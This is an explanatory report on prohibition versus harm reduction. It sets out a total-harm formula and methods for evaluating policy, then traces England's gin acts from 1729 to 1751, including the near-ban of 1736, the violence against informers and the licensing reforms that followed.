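# Prohibition or harm reduction for fast-spreading technologies: the gin era, social media and AI

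## What prohibition and harm reduction are, and how to tell which worked

Prohibition and harm reduction are two broad ways for a government to deal with a product that hurts some of its users. Under prohibition, the government tries to end the product's production, sale or use. Under harm reduction, it lets people keep using the product and tries to make that use less dangerous. Lawmakers have weighed the two for gin, cigarettes, heroin, video games and social media, and are now weighing them for AI systems. The choice is hardest when a product spreads quickly, because lawmakers have to act before they have good evidence about who gets hurt and how badly.

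English gin is a common example. Parliament tried to price most gin sellers out of business in 1736 and turned to stricter licensing in 1751. The popular lesson is that the near-ban failed and the regulation worked. To test this, a historian has to define "worked" and estimate how much gin people would have drunk if Parliament had done nothing. The same two problems arise in judging an age limit for social media or a national block on a chatbot.

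### The terms

Prohibition is a rule meant to end the making, sale or use of a product, for everyone or for one group. For example, a law may forbid shops from selling fireworks to children.

Near-prohibition is a tax or licence fee so high that lawful trade becomes impossible, although the product stays legal. A town that charged food trucks more for a permit than a truck earns in a year would soon have no lawful food trucks. Slow approval can have much the same effect. R Street, an American think tank, calls the slow federal approval process for e-cigarettes "quasi-prohibition". Unapproved imports filled the gap it left.

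Under harm reduction, a government accepts that people will keep using a product and tries to make that use less damaging. Lawmakers who require seat belts, for example, expect people to keep driving and some to drive too fast. These rules take two main forms. Quality regulation covers the product's strength, its purity or, for software, its design and behaviour. A legal limit on the lead in paint is one example. Exposure regulation limits who uses the product, where, when and how much, through licences, prices, opening hours and age limits.

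The phrase "harm reduction" comes from public health, where it first had a narrower meaning. Marlatt (1996), in *Harm Reduction*, traces it to Dutch and British services for people who injected drugs. A Dutch drug users' union, the Junkiebond, helped start Amsterdam's first needle exchange in 1984, and as fear of HIV grew, the number of needles exchanged rose from 100,000 in 1985 to 720,000 in 1988. Harm Reduction International (HRI), a non-governmental organisation, still puts people who are "unable or unwilling to stop" at the centre of its definition. HRI's *What is Harm Reduction?* (2021) defines the approach by its focus on preventing harm rather than drug use itself, and includes alcohol and tobacco as well as illegal drugs.

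Other writers have extended the term further. *Connecting Methods to Policy*, a 2026 review of alcohol research, applies it to a legal minimum price for alcohol. From here on, this report uses "harm reduction" in this wider sense, which includes regulating a legal product. This departs from HRI's use of the term for help that people can accept or refuse, since taxes and licences are compulsory.

Most policies mix the two approaches. In many countries a shop may sell cigarettes to an adult but not to a child, and the adult may smoke in the street but not in a restaurant. In *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), the psychologist Robert MacCoun described three strategies for risky behaviour that a government can pursue together: reducing the number of users, the amount they use and the harm their use causes.

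The labels also describe what a policy aims to do, and only its results can show whether it reduced harm. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter of a 2001 National Academies report on tobacco, notes that a policy aimed only at abstinence may reduce total harm more than any alternative, and that a measure designed as harm reduction may increase it.

### A formula for total harm

In 1995 the drug-policy researchers Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins, whom Marlatt quotes at length, urged the American government to stop judging its drug policy mainly by the number of users. They proposed to count total harm, which they expressed as total use multiplied by the average harm of each unit of use. MacCoun and Reuter later split "use" into two parts, which gives the version that the National Academies adopted:

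**total harm = number of users × exposure per user × harm per unit of exposure**

A unit of exposure might be a drink, a cigarette or an hour on an app. Harm can fall a long way while the number of users stays the same. Buckley and Gunnell (2007) note in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* that deaths from gas poisoning in England and Wales fell by 80 to 87 per cent between 1963 and 1971, as natural gas replaced the more poisonous coal gas. People kept using gas during this period.

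In an invented example of how the parts interact, there are 100 users, and exposure per user and harm per unit are each 1.

| | Users | Exposure per user | Harm per unit | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Ban | 40 | 1 | 2 | 80 |
| Regulation | 90 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 57.6 |

The ban drives away 60 users. The other 40 turn to illicit supply, a product made or sold outside the rules with no control over its quality or who buys it, and each unit does twice the harm. Regulation drives away only 10 users but cuts exposure and harm per unit by a fifth each, so total harm is 57.6, compared with 80 under the ban. The ban does better only if harm per unit rises to less than 1.44 times its original level (57.6 divided by 40). If it rises to more than 2.5 times, the ban is worse than no rule at all.

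So the effect of a ban depends heavily on what it does to the product that remains. Sellers of banned drink and drugs have an incentive to move to stronger forms, a pattern that R Street calls the "Iron Law of Prohibition". But a ban can also reduce harm per unit if it removes the most dangerous versions and leaves safer ones on sale. Buckley and Gunnell cite unpublished data from Sri Lanka, where the total suicide rate halved over ten years as the government banned a small number of highly lethal pesticides.

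The example also assumes that the 40 people who defy the ban are average users, but they may well be the heaviest. If each of them had been using one and a half times the average amount, total harm under the ban would be 120, above the starting point. One American study of seat-belt laws offers some support for this worry, concluding that unsafe drivers may be the least likely to buckle up when the law changes.

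Regulation has a weakness of its own, because lowering one of its three terms can raise another. A safer product may attract new users, or lead existing ones to use more. In the example, regulation would lose its advantage over the ban if the safer product drew in 125 users instead of 90, and it would be worse than no rule above about 156. With cars, later research mostly refuted a well-known 1975 study which found that drivers of safer cars took enough extra risks to cancel the gain. Drivers did speed somewhat more, and deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose, but a 1993 study estimated that air bags reduced deaths overall by between 13.8 and 26.1 per cent. The problem did arise with cigarettes. The National Academies found that "light" and filter cigarettes led more people to smoke and led smokers to smoke more each day. Because such mistakes are hard to reverse, its committee suggested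 that harm-reduction measures may have to meet a higher standard of proof than others.

The formula leaves out the benefits that people lose when they give a product up. A speed limit makes journeys longer, and a high alcohol tax falls on people whose drinking hurts nobody. The formula also leaves out the burdens of enforcement, which include police and courts, a more intrusive state and any crime that grows up around an illegal market. These burdens depend on the rule and may rise as use falls. Harm to non-users, such as the child in a smoker's house or the pedestrian in front of a faster car, is missing too unless someone adds it to the harm per unit. The National Academies count enforcement burdens and harm to non-users as part of total harm, but concede that nobody agrees on how to add up such different things. People usually give extra weight to harm to children, which is a value judgement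 that no formula can supply.

### Four questions for every case

Judging whether a rule worked requires asking how use and harm changed, what replaced the product, and what would have happened without the rule.

Use is usually the easiest to measure, and politicians tend to quote it, but use and harm can change by very different amounts. In May 2018 Scotland set a minimum price of 50 pence for a unit of alcohol (10 millilitres of pure alcohol). According to *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* (2026), evaluations estimated that sales fell by 3.0 to 3.5 per cent, while deaths wholly due to alcohol fell by 13.4 per cent. Judged by sales alone, the policy would have looked like a minor success at best. The likely reason for the difference is that the minimum price mostly affected the cheap, strong drinks that heavier drinkers on low incomes buy.

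Harm is harder to count than use, and substitution, the move from a restricted product to another one, is often harder still. Substitution can help or hurt. Methadone, a legal opioid that doctors prescribe to people addicted to heroin, keeps them dependent on a drug but greatly lowers their death rate. Substitution hurts drinkers who turn to methylated spirits when they have no money and the liquor stores are closed. Because of that risk, some people have argued for longer liquor store hours in the poorest districts of American cities, a harm-reduction measure that makes alcohol easier to get.

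### The missing comparison

The hardest of the four questions to answer is what would have happened without the rule, because nobody can observe it. A fall in use or harm after a law does not show that the law caused it, and a case from American roads illustrates why.

On 23 December 1955 Abraham Ribicoff, the governor of Connecticut, announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence, for thirty days on the first offence. Road deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff declared the programme "definitely worthwhile". Campbell and Ross re-examined the figures in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968) and were much less sure.

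Their main worry was the governor's timing. Deaths in 1955 were the highest of the decade, which is presumably why he acted then. An extreme year is usually partly bad luck, which seldom repeats, so the next year tends to look better whatever anyone does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is a particular problem when judging emergency laws, since governments tend to pass them when alarm is at its peak.

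Campbell and Ross listed other rival explanations. Some unrelated event might have cut deaths in the same year. A long trend, such as better roads or medical care, might have continued. Small numbers vary by chance. The publicity about the 1955 toll might itself have made drivers more careful. The way officials keep records can also change. Recorded suicides in Prussia jumped by 20 per cent between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the count from local police. Bans can also distort records, because sales that move underground disappear from tax accounts. Lawful sales can therefore collapse while people go on using the product much as before.

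To separate these explanations, Campbell and Ross looked at four neighbouring states that had no crackdown. Deaths per head fell in all of them in 1956, and fell more in Rhode Island than in Connecticut, which weakens the governor's claim. Over the next three years, however, Rhode Island's rate climbed while Connecticut's kept falling, which is hard to explain as a lucky year after an unlucky one. Campbell and Ross concluded that the crackdown may have worked, but that there was no "unequivocal proof". The crackdown also had side effects not counted in the death toll. Courts acquitted a larger share of drivers tried for speeding, and some people kept driving on suspended licences.

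The missing comparison is called the counterfactual. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its official guide to evaluating policy, sets out ways to approximate one. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the measure, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. A national law reaches everyone at once, which usually rules a trial out. The next best option is to compare the country with a similar place that lacks the law. Suppose, again with invented figures, that use falls by 30 per cent in a country with a ban and by 20 per cent in a neighbour without one. The method called difference-in-difference credits the ban with only the 10-point gap. It is reliable only if use in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, give Scotland's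 minimum price for alcohol as an example, because England had no such law. Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, compared the two countries from 2012 to the end of 2020.

Experts can disagree about the same numbers even when they have comparison groups. In 1998 the British government limited packs of paracetamol, a common painkiller that is dangerous in overdose, to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. Paracetamol poisoning killed an average of 212 people a year in England and Wales in the six years before the change and 154 a year in the six years after. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed compared this fall with deaths from other drugs in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (2007). Deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants had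 fallen similarly, and they found little evidence that the pack limits had caused the fall in paracetamol deaths.

Buckley and Gunnell thought the comparisons were flawed. The same law had reduced the size of aspirin packs, so a fall in aspirin deaths might be evidence that the law worked. Doctors were also moving patients to antidepressants that are less toxic in overdose, which would have reduced antidepressant deaths regardless of any rule on paracetamol. Failing to detect an effect in a statistical test also does not prove that there is none. Buckley and Gunnell thought the limits had most likely helped, but much less than the government had hoped. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*, a later short report, also links the law to fewer deaths in both the short and the longer term.

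They attributed the modest result to poor compliance. Three years after the law came in, a London study found that 46 per cent of people who went to hospital after an overdose had bought potentially toxic amounts in ways that went against the spirit of the rules.

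## Gin in England to 1743: free sale, then a near-ban

Before the 1690s most English people drank ale, beer, cider or wine, and took spirits in small amounts as medicine. By the 1730s gin, which then meant any cheap spirit made from home-grown grain, was a common drink of the London poor, and magistrates blamed it for much of the city's crime and sickness. In 1736 Parliament tried to close the trade, which it had helped to create.

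### How policy made gin cheap

England stopped trading with France after William of Orange, the Dutch ruler, took the English throne in 1689. That cut off about two million gallons of brandy a year, according to History Today's *End of the Gin Craze*. In 1690 Parliament ended the London distillers' monopoly and passed an act to encourage people to make spirits from "corn", which then meant almost any grain.

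Taxes also favoured spirits. From 1688 the government raised its excise, a tax charged by quantity, on ale and beer, but kept the duty on spirits low. Andrew Hanham, whose history of the gin acts appears in Wigan Local History's *Gin*, adds that distilling was cheap and very profitable. Alehouse keepers needed a licence, but distillers and gin sellers did not. The historian Patrick Dillon, quoted in History News Network's *The Intoxicating History of Gin*, writes that anyone who could afford a vat and a still could go into business, and that a seller needed only a cellar, a garret or a wheelbarrow.

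The law excused retailers of spirits from lodging soldiers, which drew all sorts of poor traders into the trade, as Tim Hitchcock and Robert Shoemaker point out in London Lives, their history of the city's poor.

Gin distillers bought England's surplus grain. According to Geist's *Craze*, a review of a book by the historian Jessica Warner, the owners of large estates could not sell this grain abroad and were pleased to find a new market. They later defended the trade when reformers tried to tax it.

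Good harvests in the decade after 1729 also kept real wages high, so people had more money to spend and would probably have drunk more under any tax policy. Low duties and unlicensed sale help to explain why so much of the extra money went on spirits instead of beer. Gin was far stronger than the drinks it competed with and made people drunk much faster. Brown (2023) describes in *Liquid Bewitchment* how gin shops had few chairs or tables, so that customers would drink standing up and make room for others.

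### How much gin people drank

Warner, quoted by History News Network, estimates that the average adult drank a little over a third of a gallon of cheap spirits in 1700, nearly twice that in 1720 and just above 1.3 gallons in 1729. Consumption peaked in 1743 at 2.2 gallons per adult, about ten litres a year or one small measure a day. Many adults presumably drank no gin, so the regular drinkers must have drunk much more.

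Such figures come from the excise accounts, which cover only taxed spirits and so omit gin from hidden stills. The accounts also do not show who drank the gin. Hitchcock and Shoemaker think it is impossible to prove that the poor in particular drank much more of it, or that drunkenness increased.

Popular histories give much higher numbers for London. Sky History's *18th Century Gin Craze* puts the average Londoner's consumption around 1730 at 14 gallons a year and the capital's output at ten million gallons. ADPH, the British association of public health directors, puts the average person's consumption at six gallons. Londoners probably did drink more than other people, because the trade was busiest there, but 14 gallons is hard to believe. It seems to come from dividing ten million gallons among some 700,000 people, whereas Hanham gives the whole country's output in 1730 as 3.8 million.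 Even if Londoners had drunk all of that, they would have needed more than six million untaxed gallons to reach ten million. To average even six gallons, they would have had to drink roughly every taxed gallon in the country.

Some of the exaggeration dates from the time. In 1726 a committee of magistrates counted 6,187 places selling spirits in Middlesex and Westminster alone, which Hitchcock and Shoemaker find implausible. Ten years later Thomas Wilson, a clergyman, used a figure of 400,000, about two-thirds of London's inhabitants, in a pamphlet against gin. In the preface to the second edition he hinted that the true number might be half as large, but he left the original in the text, as Warner notes in *Faith in Numbers* (2011). Later writers have added their own errors. Williams, in *Spirit of the Age*, criticises one for taking a constable's ratio of one gin shop to every five houses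 in Holborn, the heart of the trade, and applying it to all of London.

### The acts of 1729 and 1733

Parliament first tried to restrain the trade in the spring of 1729, with a bill that passed in three weeks. The act set a duty of 5 shillings a gallon on gin, made retailers buy a licence for £20 a year and banned street selling. The ban mainly affected women who made a poor living selling gin by the glass.

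The act covered gin but not raw, unflavoured spirit, so sellers soon left out the flavouring. The resulting drink was as strong as gin, and Londoners called it "Parliamentary Brandy". The act had many other exemptions, and officials had no effective way to stop unlicensed sales.

Landowners who supplied the distilleries feared for their grain sales and pressed for repeal of the first gin act, which Parliament granted in 1733. The government also passed new laws to encourage people to make and export spirits. A second gin act that year left established shops alone and set heavy fines for street sellers. Most street sellers were too poor to pay, and magistrates prosecuted very few. Domestic production of spirits rose from 3.8 million gallons in 1730 to 6.4 million in 1735.

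### The near-ban of 1736

The campaign for a tougher law was small but well organised. Sir Joseph Jekyll, a senior judge, led it in the Commons. Wilson, the son of a bishop of the same name, and the scientist Stephen Hales wrote against gin. The Society for Promoting Christian Knowledge supported the campaign, as did the societies for the reformation of manners, private groups that prosecuted people for vice. In January 1736 the Middlesex magistrates told Parliament that gin had already killed thousands, that mothers who drank it had weak and sickly babies, and that some gave it to children too young to walk. Nicholls, in *A new kind of drunkenness*, describes the law the campaigners wanted as "in its nature a prohibition".

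Distillers published pamphlets in their own defence. Sir Robert Walpole, the prime minister, was uneasy because a duty high enough to stop people drinking gin would also end the revenue from taxing it, but he felt obliged to accept Jekyll's bill. His opponents used the issue against him, and one of them, William Pulteney, attacked the bill for its class bias, as Peter Clark records in *The ‘Mother Gin’ Controversy in the Early Eighteenth Century* (1988).

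The act passed in May and took effect at the end of September. It put a duty of 20 shillings a gallon on gin sold by retail (less than two gallons at a time) and raised the licence fee to £50 a year. According to Difford's Guide's *History of gin*, £50 was 14 months' wages for a skilled craftsman. Ordinary sellers could not afford to trade lawfully, so the act was a near-prohibition. Clark writes that it threatened to close the spirits trade overnight.

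Anyone who sold gin without a licence faced a £10 fine. Half went to the informer and half to the parish officers who looked after the poor. A seller who could not pay served two months' hard labour in a house of correction, a kind of prison.

In September letters went round London calling for an uprising. One, which Past Tense's *Today in drunken London history, 1736* (2019) reprints, asked sellers to stay open on the eve of the act, give gin away to the crowd and finish with bonfires. The password was "Sir Robert and Sir Joseph", after Walpole and Jekyll. The uprising did not happen. Walpole had doubled the guards at St James's, Kensington and Whitehall, and HeinOnline's *The Sad, Drunken Saga of the 18th Century Gin Craze* (2023) adds that soldiers protected Jekyll's house.

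Many accounts claim that only two people ever bought the £50 licence. Hitchcock and Shoemaker put the number at twenty, and report that the act raised only £500 in duty. If all of that came from the charge of 20 shillings a gallon, retailers paid it on just 500 gallons. London had thousands of gin sellers, so by either count nearly all of them either stopped selling or broke the law.

### Informers and the crowd

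In the first months almost nobody had a reason to enforce the act, because an informer earned £5 from each £10 fine only if the seller paid, and most sellers could not. In 1737 Parliament allowed the excise office to pay the reward when the seller had no money. Difford's Guide equates £5 with about six weeks' wages for a skilled craftsman. People began informing for a living, and prosecutions rose sharply.

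A typical case began when an informer, often a poor man or woman from the same neighbourhood, went to a seller who knew them and asked for a drink. Some informers claimed to need it as medicine. The informer then swore to the purchase before a magistrate or the excise authorities, who could convict without a jury. The seller paid the fine or went to hard labour, and the informer collected the reward.

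The number of convictions is uncertain. Press reports put the total at 12,000 by August 1738, which Hitchcock and Shoemaker call wildly overstated. They count 435 convictions in excise cases in the months to March 1738, and say magistrates punished several hundred more street sellers. They also write that almost 200 informers prosecuted thousands of Londoners, so the total over the life of the act was probably higher than these counts. Thomas De Veil, the magistrate who did most to enforce the act, kept sending newspapers the names of sellers he convicted, which may have made the campaign look bigger than it was.

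Most of the accused were poor, and many were women. *Sex differences in the neural mechanisms mediating addiction*, a scientific review citing an earlier work, reports that women made up 75 per cent of the gin sellers who came before a magistrate in the clampdown of 1738. The review does not explain the figure, but street selling was easy for women to take up because it needed no shop and very little money.

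Sellers found ways to avoid the informers. Some sold "sangree", a strong drink made from Madeira wine, which the act did not cover. Others sold two gallons, a lawful quantity, on long credit and let the customer take it away a little at a time. A newspaper described a third method, the "puss and mew", in February 1738. The buyer stepped into an entry and called "puss", and the seller, hidden behind the wall, answered "mew" and pushed out a drawer. The buyer put money in it, and the seller pulled it back and returned it with gin inside. Because the seller stayed out of sight, an informer could not testify against them.

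Neighbours hated informers for tricking people who trusted them. On 16 August 1738 Sarah Miller stood outside Anne Adams's home and screamed that Adams had bought her scarlet cloak with informers' money. Twenty or thirty passers-by joined in, and Adams was so frightened that she miscarried. Crowds made other informers ride on an ass, or threw them into ditches or the Thames. Hitchcock and Shoemaker count 57 reported attacks on informers and seven riots against them while the act was in force, and crowds beat at least four informers to death. According to Geist, one victim died after someone poured boiling water down his throat.

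Warner writes that informers were attacked in London almost every day between 1736 and 1738. Even if all 57 reported attacks took place in those two years, that would be about one a fortnight. Her claim can be right only if most attacks went unreported.

Crowds turned on magistrates and excise officers too, gathering outside their houses or the Excise Office at least nine times. The most serious of these riots took place on 23 January 1738, after De Veil ordered the arrest of Edward Arnold, who had threatened to kill the informer Martha Beezley. She and another informer took shelter in De Veil's house while more than a thousand people gathered outside. De Veil read the Riot Act, the formal order to disperse, and Roger Allen allegedly urged the crowd to pull the house down and murder the two informers. Soldiers ended the riot. De Veil prosecuted Allen in the King's Bench, perhaps to avoid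 a sympathetic jury at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, but the jury acquitted him. Allen told his supporters that the verdict had preserved "the great liberty of mobbing a justice now and then". Edward Parker, an excise officer who had testified against him, said that many witnesses were afterwards too frightened to appear in gin cases.

Opponents of the act also used the courts against informers. Of the 63 most active informers, 19 faced charges of perjury or extortion. Among all informers, courts convicted 17 of the 26 charged with perjury and 14 of the 15 charged with extortion. Hitchcock and Shoemaker think many of the charges were vexatious, but some of the corruption was real. In December 1738 it came out that Parker had been keeping the half of the fines that belonged to the poor.

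By then the officials enforcing the act were giving up. Constables became unwilling to arrest sellers, the excise commissioners reduced fines and obstructed informers, and magistrates convicted fewer people. Some parishes returned the fines because the sellers were poor. Clifford Phillips, a magistrate who had helped write the 1736 petition against gin, now objected that informers were stopping poor families from earning an honest living. In July 1738 the government dismissed him, along with 41 other Westminster magistrates and 75 from Middlesex, many of whom sat on both benches. The government did not have to give reasons, but trouble over the gin acts was probably one.

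In May 1738 Parliament tried to protect informers by making it a felony to attack one. Convictions rose briefly, but the attacks continued, and after 1738 the authorities enforced the act only lightly.

Historians explain this retreat in different ways. Hitchcock and Shoemaker say that ordinary Londoners defeated the act, and Clark also attributes its end to protest. Hanham puts more weight on the government's priorities, arguing that Walpole's ministers cared more about open defiance of the law than about gin, and that magistrates went back to their usual inactivity once the riots stopped. Both explanations may be partly right. The crowds made enforcement expensive and dangerous, and ministers who worried about losing gin revenue had little reason to persist.

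### What happened to drinking and harm

Consumption fell in 1737, when the authorities began to pay rewards in every case, but it soon rose again and by 1740 was above its 1736 level. *Can legislation prevent debauchery?* (Warner, Her and colleagues, 2001) found that each major gin act had only a short-term effect. The 1736 act covered all of Great Britain, so there is no comparison region, and drinking might have grown even faster without it. But the act plainly failed to close the trade, which was Parliament's aim.

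The excise accounts remained fairly useful after the 1736 act because its 20-shilling duty fell on retailers, while distillers could go on making spirits and paying the older, lower duty. Gin that an unlicensed seller bought from a lawful distiller therefore still appeared in the accounts. This is how the accounts could record millions of gallons of spirits while retailers paid only £500 in duty. They missed gin from hidden stills, and nobody knows how much of it there was.

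Popular accounts often claim that the near-ban of 1736 poisoned people because illicit gin, with turpentine and even sulphuric acid in it, was more dangerous than the legal product had been. The evidence for this is weak. Brown lists turpentine among the ordinary additives of English gin, along with juniper berries, coriander seeds and orange peel. In an interview for the American Booksellers Association's *The Tale of Terrible, Terrible Hooch*, Warner said that gin of the period was made from mouldy grain, with fruit and other flavours to hide the taste, so drinkers were buying bad gin whether or not the seller had a licence. If most illegal sellers went on buying from the same distillers, the quality had no obvious reason to fall. Hidden stills may have made something worse, but popular accounts usually give no count of poisonings before and after the near-ban.

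It is also uncertain how much of London's misery gin caused. ADPH links heavy drinking by mothers to a death rate of 75 per cent among London children under five between 1730 and 1749. Ernest Abel, in *The gin epidemic* (2001), argues that overcrowding and poverty caused the city's social problems and that the surge in gin drinking only accompanied them. If he is right, even a successful ban would have left most of the suffering in place. The harm from enforcement is clearer, and included the deaths of informers and months of hard labour for sellers who could not pay a fine.

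### Repeal for revenue

By 1743 Britain was fighting in the War of the Austrian Succession, and the government urgently needed money. The existing duty raised little because almost nobody paid it. Parliament cut the retail licence from £50 to 20 shillings (£1) and lowered the penalties for selling without one.

Hanham writes that the duty fell, while Hitchcock and Shoemaker write that it rose. Both could be right if they mean different duties. The new act removed the duty of 20 shillings a gallon that retailers had mostly avoided, and it probably increased the much smaller duty that distillers paid. The bill's title fits this reading, since it describes repealing "certain duties" on spirits and laying "other duties" in their place. The title is preserved in a catalogue entry for the House of Lords' *The Lords protest*.

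The House of Lords debated the bill in February 1743. The writer Samuel Johnson wrote a version of the speeches, which is better evidence of the arguments made than of anyone's exact words. In his *Debate On Spirituous Liquors*, a supporter argues that cheaper licences will end secret selling and that more expensive gin will make the common people drink less. In modern terms, this is a case for harm reduction. According to a supporter, opponents warned that the bill would fill the country with sickness and crime. Lord Chesterfield, who spoke against it, complained in *Lord Chesterfield's first speech on the Gin act* that the Commons had rushed it through.

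The supporters may have believed their argument, but the war better explains why Parliament acted when it did. Enforcement had been weak since 1738 and consumption had been above its 1736 level since 1740, yet the 1736 act had stayed in place. Hitchcock and Shoemaker describe the 1743 act as mainly a way to raise money. It also ended rewards to informers when the seller was too poor to pay the fine. Few people prosecuted after that. According to Dillon, no British Parliament tried to eradicate gin-drinking again, although a 1751 act tightened the rules on who could sell gin.

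## Gin in England after 1743: licences, duties and the end of the craze

Between 1743 and 1751 Parliament replaced its near-ban on gin with licences and duties that ordinary traders could comply with. Andrew Hanham's *The Gin Acts, 1729-51* (Wigan Local History) reports that spirits consumption fell from 8.5 million gallons in 1751 to 2.1 million in 1760. Many writers credit the licences and duties with this fall, but part of it happened under a prohibition, because Parliament banned distilling from grain between 1757 and 1760.

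### Cheap licences, 1743 to 1750

The £1 licence of 1743 was only for alehouse keepers and victuallers, who sold food and drink, according to notes published by the Georgian Papers Programme, which puts papers from the Royal Archives online. Anyone else who sold spirits risked a £10 fine or two months' hard labour. The grocers, pawnbrokers, tobacconists and barbers who Brown says sold gin as a sideline had no legal way to continue.

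The rule was meant to move gin into houses that magistrates already supervised. An alehouse keeper needed a magistrate's permission to trade at all, and so had much more to lose by breaking the rules than a woman selling gin from a basket.

With the retail duty gone, the government relied on the duty that distillers paid. Yeomans (2018) explains in *Taxation, State Formation and Governmentality* that governments preferred to tax producers because there were few enough of them for excise officers to watch, and the officers had powers to search premises, seize goods and make arrests. Distillers' duties rose during the War of the Austrian Succession.

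Ministers argued that people would obey moderate rules more readily, according to Spartacus Educational's *1751 Gin Act*. The government also had money at stake, having borrowed £1 million at 3 per cent against the new licence duties, according to notes in the Georgian Papers Programme. If the £1 licence fees alone had to cover the £30,000 annual interest, the Treasury needed 30,000 licensed sellers, which would conflict with an aim of shrinking the trade.

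The 1743 rules barred distillers from selling by retail in their own shops. In 1747 Parliament let them do so again if they bought a licence. This undid part of the earlier reform, because a distiller's shop was not an alehouse and its owner had a strong incentive to sell as much as possible.

Unlicensed selling also continued. Hanham repeats a report that London had more than 17,000 gin shops in 1749 and that courts had convicted over 4,000 people of selling without a licence. The number of shops is doubtful. Warner's *Faith in Numbers* cites an estimate of about 675,000 for London's population, which would mean one gin shop for every 40 people, including children. The number of convictions is also surprising, since Hitchcock and Shoemaker found that few people prosecuted sellers after 1743. If that number is right, a fee of £1 did not bring the whole trade inside the law. This may be because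 someone who sold gin from a rented room could not buy a licence without first becoming an alehouse keeper, so for the poorest sellers the 1743 act was still a ban.

### The campaign and the act of 1751

Public alarm about gin returned at the end of the 1740s, along with fear of crime. In 1751 a House of Commons committee blamed gin for a rise in robbery and murder, and Bristol, Manchester, Norwich and several London parishes petitioned for tighter rules. Henry Fielding, a novelist and London magistrate, led the campaign. A University of Victoria teaching document summarises his fears that addicted men could not work, were destroying their families and set their children a bad example.

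The artist William Hogarth supported the campaign with a pair of prints. *Gin Lane* shows a half-dressed mother in the poor district of St Giles letting her baby fall from her lap, while others pawn their belongings and a man hangs dead. *Beer Street* shows healthy workers resting with a drink after their labour. London Museum's *Drinking to destruction* calls *Gin Lane* powerful propaganda and warns against reading it as a picture of reality. However, the mother may be partly based on a real woman, Judith Dufour, who, according to World History Commons' *Gin Lane (1751)*, took her two-year-old out of a workhouse, strangled the child and sold its clothes to buy gin. The prints attacked gin but praised beer, so Hogarth was recommending substitution rather than abstinence.

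Henry Pelham's government consulted the distillers before it drafted the new act, and the bill met little opposition in the Commons. The act took effect on 1 July 1751. The table compares its retail rules with the earlier ones.

| Year of act | Yearly retail licence | Who could lawfully sell gin by the glass |
|---|---|---|
| 1736 | £50 | Anyone who could pay |
| 1743 | £1 | Alehouse keepers and victuallers |
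| 1747 | £1, with a separate licence for distillers | The same, plus licensed distillers |
| 1751 | £2 | Licensed sellers whose premises were above a set rent and who paid local rates |

The 1751 act doubled the licence fee Parliament had set in 1743, to £2 a year, and its title describes an "additional duty" on licences. An established shopkeeper could probably afford this, but it was a heavy cost for a street seller. Several popular histories, including Sky History and Loxton, in *What Was the Gin Craze?*, write that the act lowered the fee, which is true only by comparison with the £50 of 1736.

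The rent rule probably mattered more than the fee. Parliament meant it to remove gin from cellars, garrets and stalls, and leave it with established householders whom officials could locate and fine. Parliament also repealed the 1747 act that let distillers run retail shops, and barred distillers from supplying unlicensed sellers. Under the 1736 act, officials had to catch each seller separately, usually with an informer's help. After 1751 they could also pursue the distiller who supplied the sellers. According to Newcastle University's *Drinking Gin*, people caught selling illegally now went to prison.

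The duty on spirits rose slightly in 1751. Yeomans cites an estimate that the 1736 act would have multiplied the retail price of gin by ten, which gave sellers a huge incentive to break the law. The 1751 increase gave them a much smaller one. Distillers also got a refund of duty on spirits they exported, so they and the landowners who grew their grain had another market if the English drank less.

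### The popular lesson

In an essay on the control of vice, the economist John Kay takes the usual view that the act of 1736 failed because it tried to price gin out of working people's reach, while the later laws were "relatively effective" because they encouraged licensed trade by respectable producers. History Today goes further and credits the act of June 1751 with finally banishing gin from London.

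There is a good case for this view. On Hanham's figures, spirits consumption fell by about 31 per cent between 1751 and 1752. Loxton gives a bigger drop of 39 per cent, from 7 million imperial gallons to 4.25 million. The English gallon of the time was about a sixth smaller than the imperial gallon, which could explain the difference between the two writers' figures for 1751 but only part of it for 1752. The new rules also seem to have been much easier to enforce. The acts of 1736 to 1738 led to riots, perjury trials and the killing of informers, while in 1751 the trade cooperated with the government.

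The 1743 act fits the lesson less well, because it was also moderate regulation and eight years later Parliament thought the problem bad enough to legislate again. Warner, quoted by History News Network, dates the peak of 2.2 gallons a head to 1743, while *The Water of Life and Death* (Cockx, Meloni and Swinnen, 2019) dates it to 1745. On either date, drinking stopped growing soon after the cheap licences came in, so the act may have helped to halt the growth. But for some years afterwards people still drank far more than their grandparents had.

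### What Warner and colleagues found

The best-known statistical test of the gin acts is the 2001 study by Warner and colleagues, which covers 1700 to 1771. They used time series analysis, which tests whether changes in one quantity over time follow changes in others, to explain the amount of distilled spirits people drank. Possible explanations included taxes and real wages (wages adjusted for prices). They combined the statistics with evidence from written sources.

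The analysis includes wages because their effect on drinking could easily be mistaken for the effect of a law. If Parliament raised the duty on gin in a year when bread became expensive, drinking might fall because people had less money left over, yet the duty would seem to have worked. An analysis that includes both wages and taxes can try to separate their effects. The long period also helps because it contains years when wages changed and the law did not.

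Warner and colleagues found that each of three major gin acts, presumably those of 1729, 1736 and 1751, reduced drinking only briefly before it rose again. They thought this was consistent with the state's limited resources for local enforcement. The 1751 act followed the same pattern and, in their view, succeeded "by accident rather than by design", contrary to what people at the time and many later historians assumed.

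They also suggest that the gin epidemic ran its course much as more recent drug scares have, with consumption rising, peaking and then falling only after many people had experienced the damage that spirits did. This is plausible, since someone who had seen neighbours or parents ruined by gin might well avoid it, and new drinkers would then become scarcer as old ones died. It also fits a peak in the mid-1740s, when Parliament was making gin easier to sell legally. But it is hard to test, because excise figures record gallons and give no direct evidence of why people drank less. A gradual change of mind also fits poorly with a drop of a third in a single year.

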